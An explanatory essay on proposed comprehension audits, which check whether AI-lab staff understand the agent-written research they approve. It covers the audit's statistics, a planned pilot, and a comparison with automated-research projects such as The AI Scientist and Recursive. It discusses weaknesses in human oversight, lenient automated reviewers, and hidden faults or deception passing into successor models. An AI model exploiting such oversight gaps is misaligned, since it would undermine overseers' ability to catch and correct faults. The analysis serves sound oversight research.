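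The team must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and the process they followed. They need only good familiarity with the findings and analysis. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers generally can't. Different people can answer different questions, as long as somebody can answer each important one. The auditors check whether the team had this understanding when it approved the work.

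After a failure, the company must pause the release and internal use of every system that depends on the contribution until the team has fixed the problem and the auditors have confirmed the fix. The restrictions stay in place during an appeal. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the same restrictions apply until it does. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. Individuals aren't punished, because staff who feared for their jobs would have more reason to hide what they don't know.

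Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented cases, which they drafted with Claude. In one, a team has built a program that tests training settings and automatically passes the best model to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, and people reviewed every pull request. The team leader explains the design well and tells the auditors that the program ignores any run that stops early. When the auditors ask to see the code that does this, a colleague finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a run that stopped early could beat a completed one. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails.

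In the other case, an engineer gets a strange test result, runs the test again and reports only the second result. The engineer can't justify leaving out the first, but can describe exactly what happened and which causes were plausible. The team passes, with advice to be more rigorous. The audit therefore tests only whether people know what they did, and a company would still need other checks on the quality of its research.

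### What 17 audits can find

Auditors can't examine everything, so Bodkin and colleagues rely partly on random samples. If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 25%, each audit has a 75% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 17 audits all find nothing is 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.8%, so the chance of finding at least one failure is just over 99%. With 16 audits, it would be just under 99%.

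| Share of contributions that would fail | Chance that 17 audits find at least one | Audits needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99% | 17 |
| 10% | 83% | 44 |
| 5% | 58% | 90 |
| 1% | 16% | 459 |

The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, 17 audits would have a 90% chance of finding a failure at the 25% rate, and the company would need 35 audits to reach 99%.

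Seventeen clean audits would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A single failure is quite likely even when only 5% of the work would fail, so it is a reason to look more closely rather than proof that staff have lost track of their work. Seventeen random audits would also probably miss a single dangerous contribution, since they would cover fewer than 2% of 1,000 contributions. Bodkin and colleagues therefore also let auditors choose work that is important, new or thinly reviewed.

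An audit takes very little of the company staff's time. For a pilot of 22 audits, Bodkin and colleagues expect two auditors to work full-time for three months, about 1,000 hours in all, and the company's staff to spend about 150 hours. At that rate, 17 audits a quarter would take about 116 staff hours, or about seven minutes for each of 1,000 researchers.

### An untested method

Nobody has yet run a comprehension audit at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues call the lack of real-world experience a meaningful limitation and describe their grading criteria as immature. Few organisations have the expertise to run one, and those that do depend on AI companies for access, which may make them reluctant to fail a company. Secret projects could escape the audits, although a project that needs a lot of computing power is hard to hide inside a company.

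The proposed pilot would measure whether auditors agree with each other at least 90% of the time, whether they can prepare within their budget and how often they find small gaps. If they found none, the pilot couldn't show whether the staff understood their work well or the auditors were asking the wrong questions. A company could find out which by including some teams that had deliberately accepted agents' work without reading it. If auditors couldn't tell these teams from the others, the method would not be worth making compulsory.

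The pilot would also leave out the most difficult part, which is having to stop work after a failure. Seventeen audits a quarter at a 10% failure rate would produce one or two failures. If one involved code that the next big training run needed, the run would have to wait while the team learned what its agents had written. Bodkin and colleagues expect such delays to put companies under pressure to weaken the audits, and consider binding rules for all competitors the best protection.

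### The case for research without people

Some researchers want to automate the whole research process. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) present The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, writes code, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. They argue that such systems could greatly accelerate scientific discovery if people develop them responsibly.

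Bodkin and colleagues describe this as an agenda for automating AI research without human inspection, but in their own test Yamada and colleagues selected the most promising output by hand at each stage. They submitted three papers to a workshop at a leading conference, with the organisers' consent. One scored well enough to be accepted, though the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. They withdrew it, as planned, because they thought scientists should first agree on standards for such work. They also acknowledge that some weaknesses, such as confident errors, could persist and prevent people from trusting the output.

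The system used models that are now several generations old, so its papers are a poor guide to what agents can produce today. Its automated reviewer is more relevant to human approval, because it shows how two judges can be equally accurate and still approve very different work. On 2025 conference papers, the automated reviewer and human reviewers both had a balanced accuracy of 66%, which is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers.

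| | Human reviewers | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of papers worth accepting that they rejected | 52% | 17% |
| Share of papers worth rejecting that they accepted | 17% | 52% |

If 30 of 100 papers deserved acceptance, human reviewers would accept about 14 of them and 12 of the other 70. The automated reviewer would accept 25 of them and 36 of the other 70. The comparison is rough because the two sets of papers came from different conferences. A lenient reviewer is useful when agents are searching for ideas and a later test can reject the bad ones, but it is a poor choice for deciding whether a new model is safe enough to work on its successor.

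Recursive, led by Richard Socher, aims to build self-improving AI. In Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI*, Socher calls this the clearest path to superintelligence. "AI is code, and AI can code," he says, so a company that closes the loop properly could automate the scientific method. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, his co-founder Tim Rocktäschel borrows the idea of an "information barrier" from the novelist Stanisław Lem, meaning the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up. Recursive wants to get past it by automating science, starting with AI research.

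Rocktäschel and Bodkin both think that machines can produce more than people can absorb. Bodkin sees this as a reason to hold back work that nobody understands, while Rocktäschel sees people's limited understanding as the obstacle to remove. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* makes a case similar to Rocktäschel's for moving beyond the "human-bound limits" of how companies tune AI today. Several of Yamada's co-authors work at Sakana AI.

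These researchers recognise the dangers. Recursive promises to prioritise safety throughout. Clune, who co-founded Recursive and worked on The AI Scientist, writes in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that he has lost sleep over the question for years. But the researchers argue more fully for speed than for the claim that automated checks will be good enough. Bodkin and colleagues note that both Recursive and the researchers behind The AI Scientist acknowledge that safety is an unsolved research problem.

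### Does approval without understanding protect anything?

Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless", which is right as far as filtering out bad work goes. An approver who can't tell good changes from bad ones and approves 99 in every 100 will stop about 1% of the bad ones, the same as if she rejected changes at random at that rate. Her approval may even do harm if colleagues skip their own checks because they believe she has checked the work.

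An approver who doesn't understand the work can still stop it when something visibly goes wrong. In July 2026, people at OpenAI shut down research without understanding everything their agents had written, which they could do because the agents depended on a service that people controlled. Requiring a signature before the next step preserves that kind of control, but it doesn't help with faults that nobody notices. Hidden faults are especially dangerous in self-improvement because they can pass into the next model, where they may be impossible to detect and hard to remove.

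For some work, a reliable check can replace human understanding. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes an automated system that proved a mathematical conjecture, and the proof checker Lean verified the result. A mathematician who understands the statement Lean checked can trust the result without following the argument, though Clark notes that people still need to make sense of such results. No comparable program can establish that a new training recipe hasn't made a model deceptive, so a person who approves the recipe has to rely on her own understanding or on incomplete tests.

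Accountability can also encourage understanding. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. But the effect probably depends on having enough time to check. Someone held responsible for 200 changes a day that she can't read can be blamed for mistakes, but she won't understand the changes any better.

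### Must a useful approval cost time?

An approval need not make agents wait, but somebody has to spend time on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal rule that would limit the wait. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, would have to evaluate leading models before release, but it could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The strength of the check would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. If an evaluation needed 60 days and the deadline was 30, developers could release models with the evaluation half done.

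Inside a company, people can learn about the work while agents are doing it. Suppose an employee needs two days to understand a contribution well enough to pass an audit. If agents take ten days to produce it, she can follow along without delaying it. If they take one day, she will delay it unless several colleagues divide the audit questions.

Dividing the questions shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total hours. If a researcher spent half of every week understanding her agents' work, she could answer for a little over one such contribution a week. If her agents finished five, nobody would understand nearly four of them. The company could produce less, accept work that would fail an audit, or reserve human understanding for the contributions that matter most, such as changes to how it trains or monitors its next model.

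The last option seems the best use of scarce attention, and it is compatible with a fixed wait before a new model may do AI research. During those nine months, staff could study the model and users could find faults that the company's tests had missed. The wait would delay research even if nobody used the time well, whereas an audit would take little time when people understood their work and could stop a release when they didn't.
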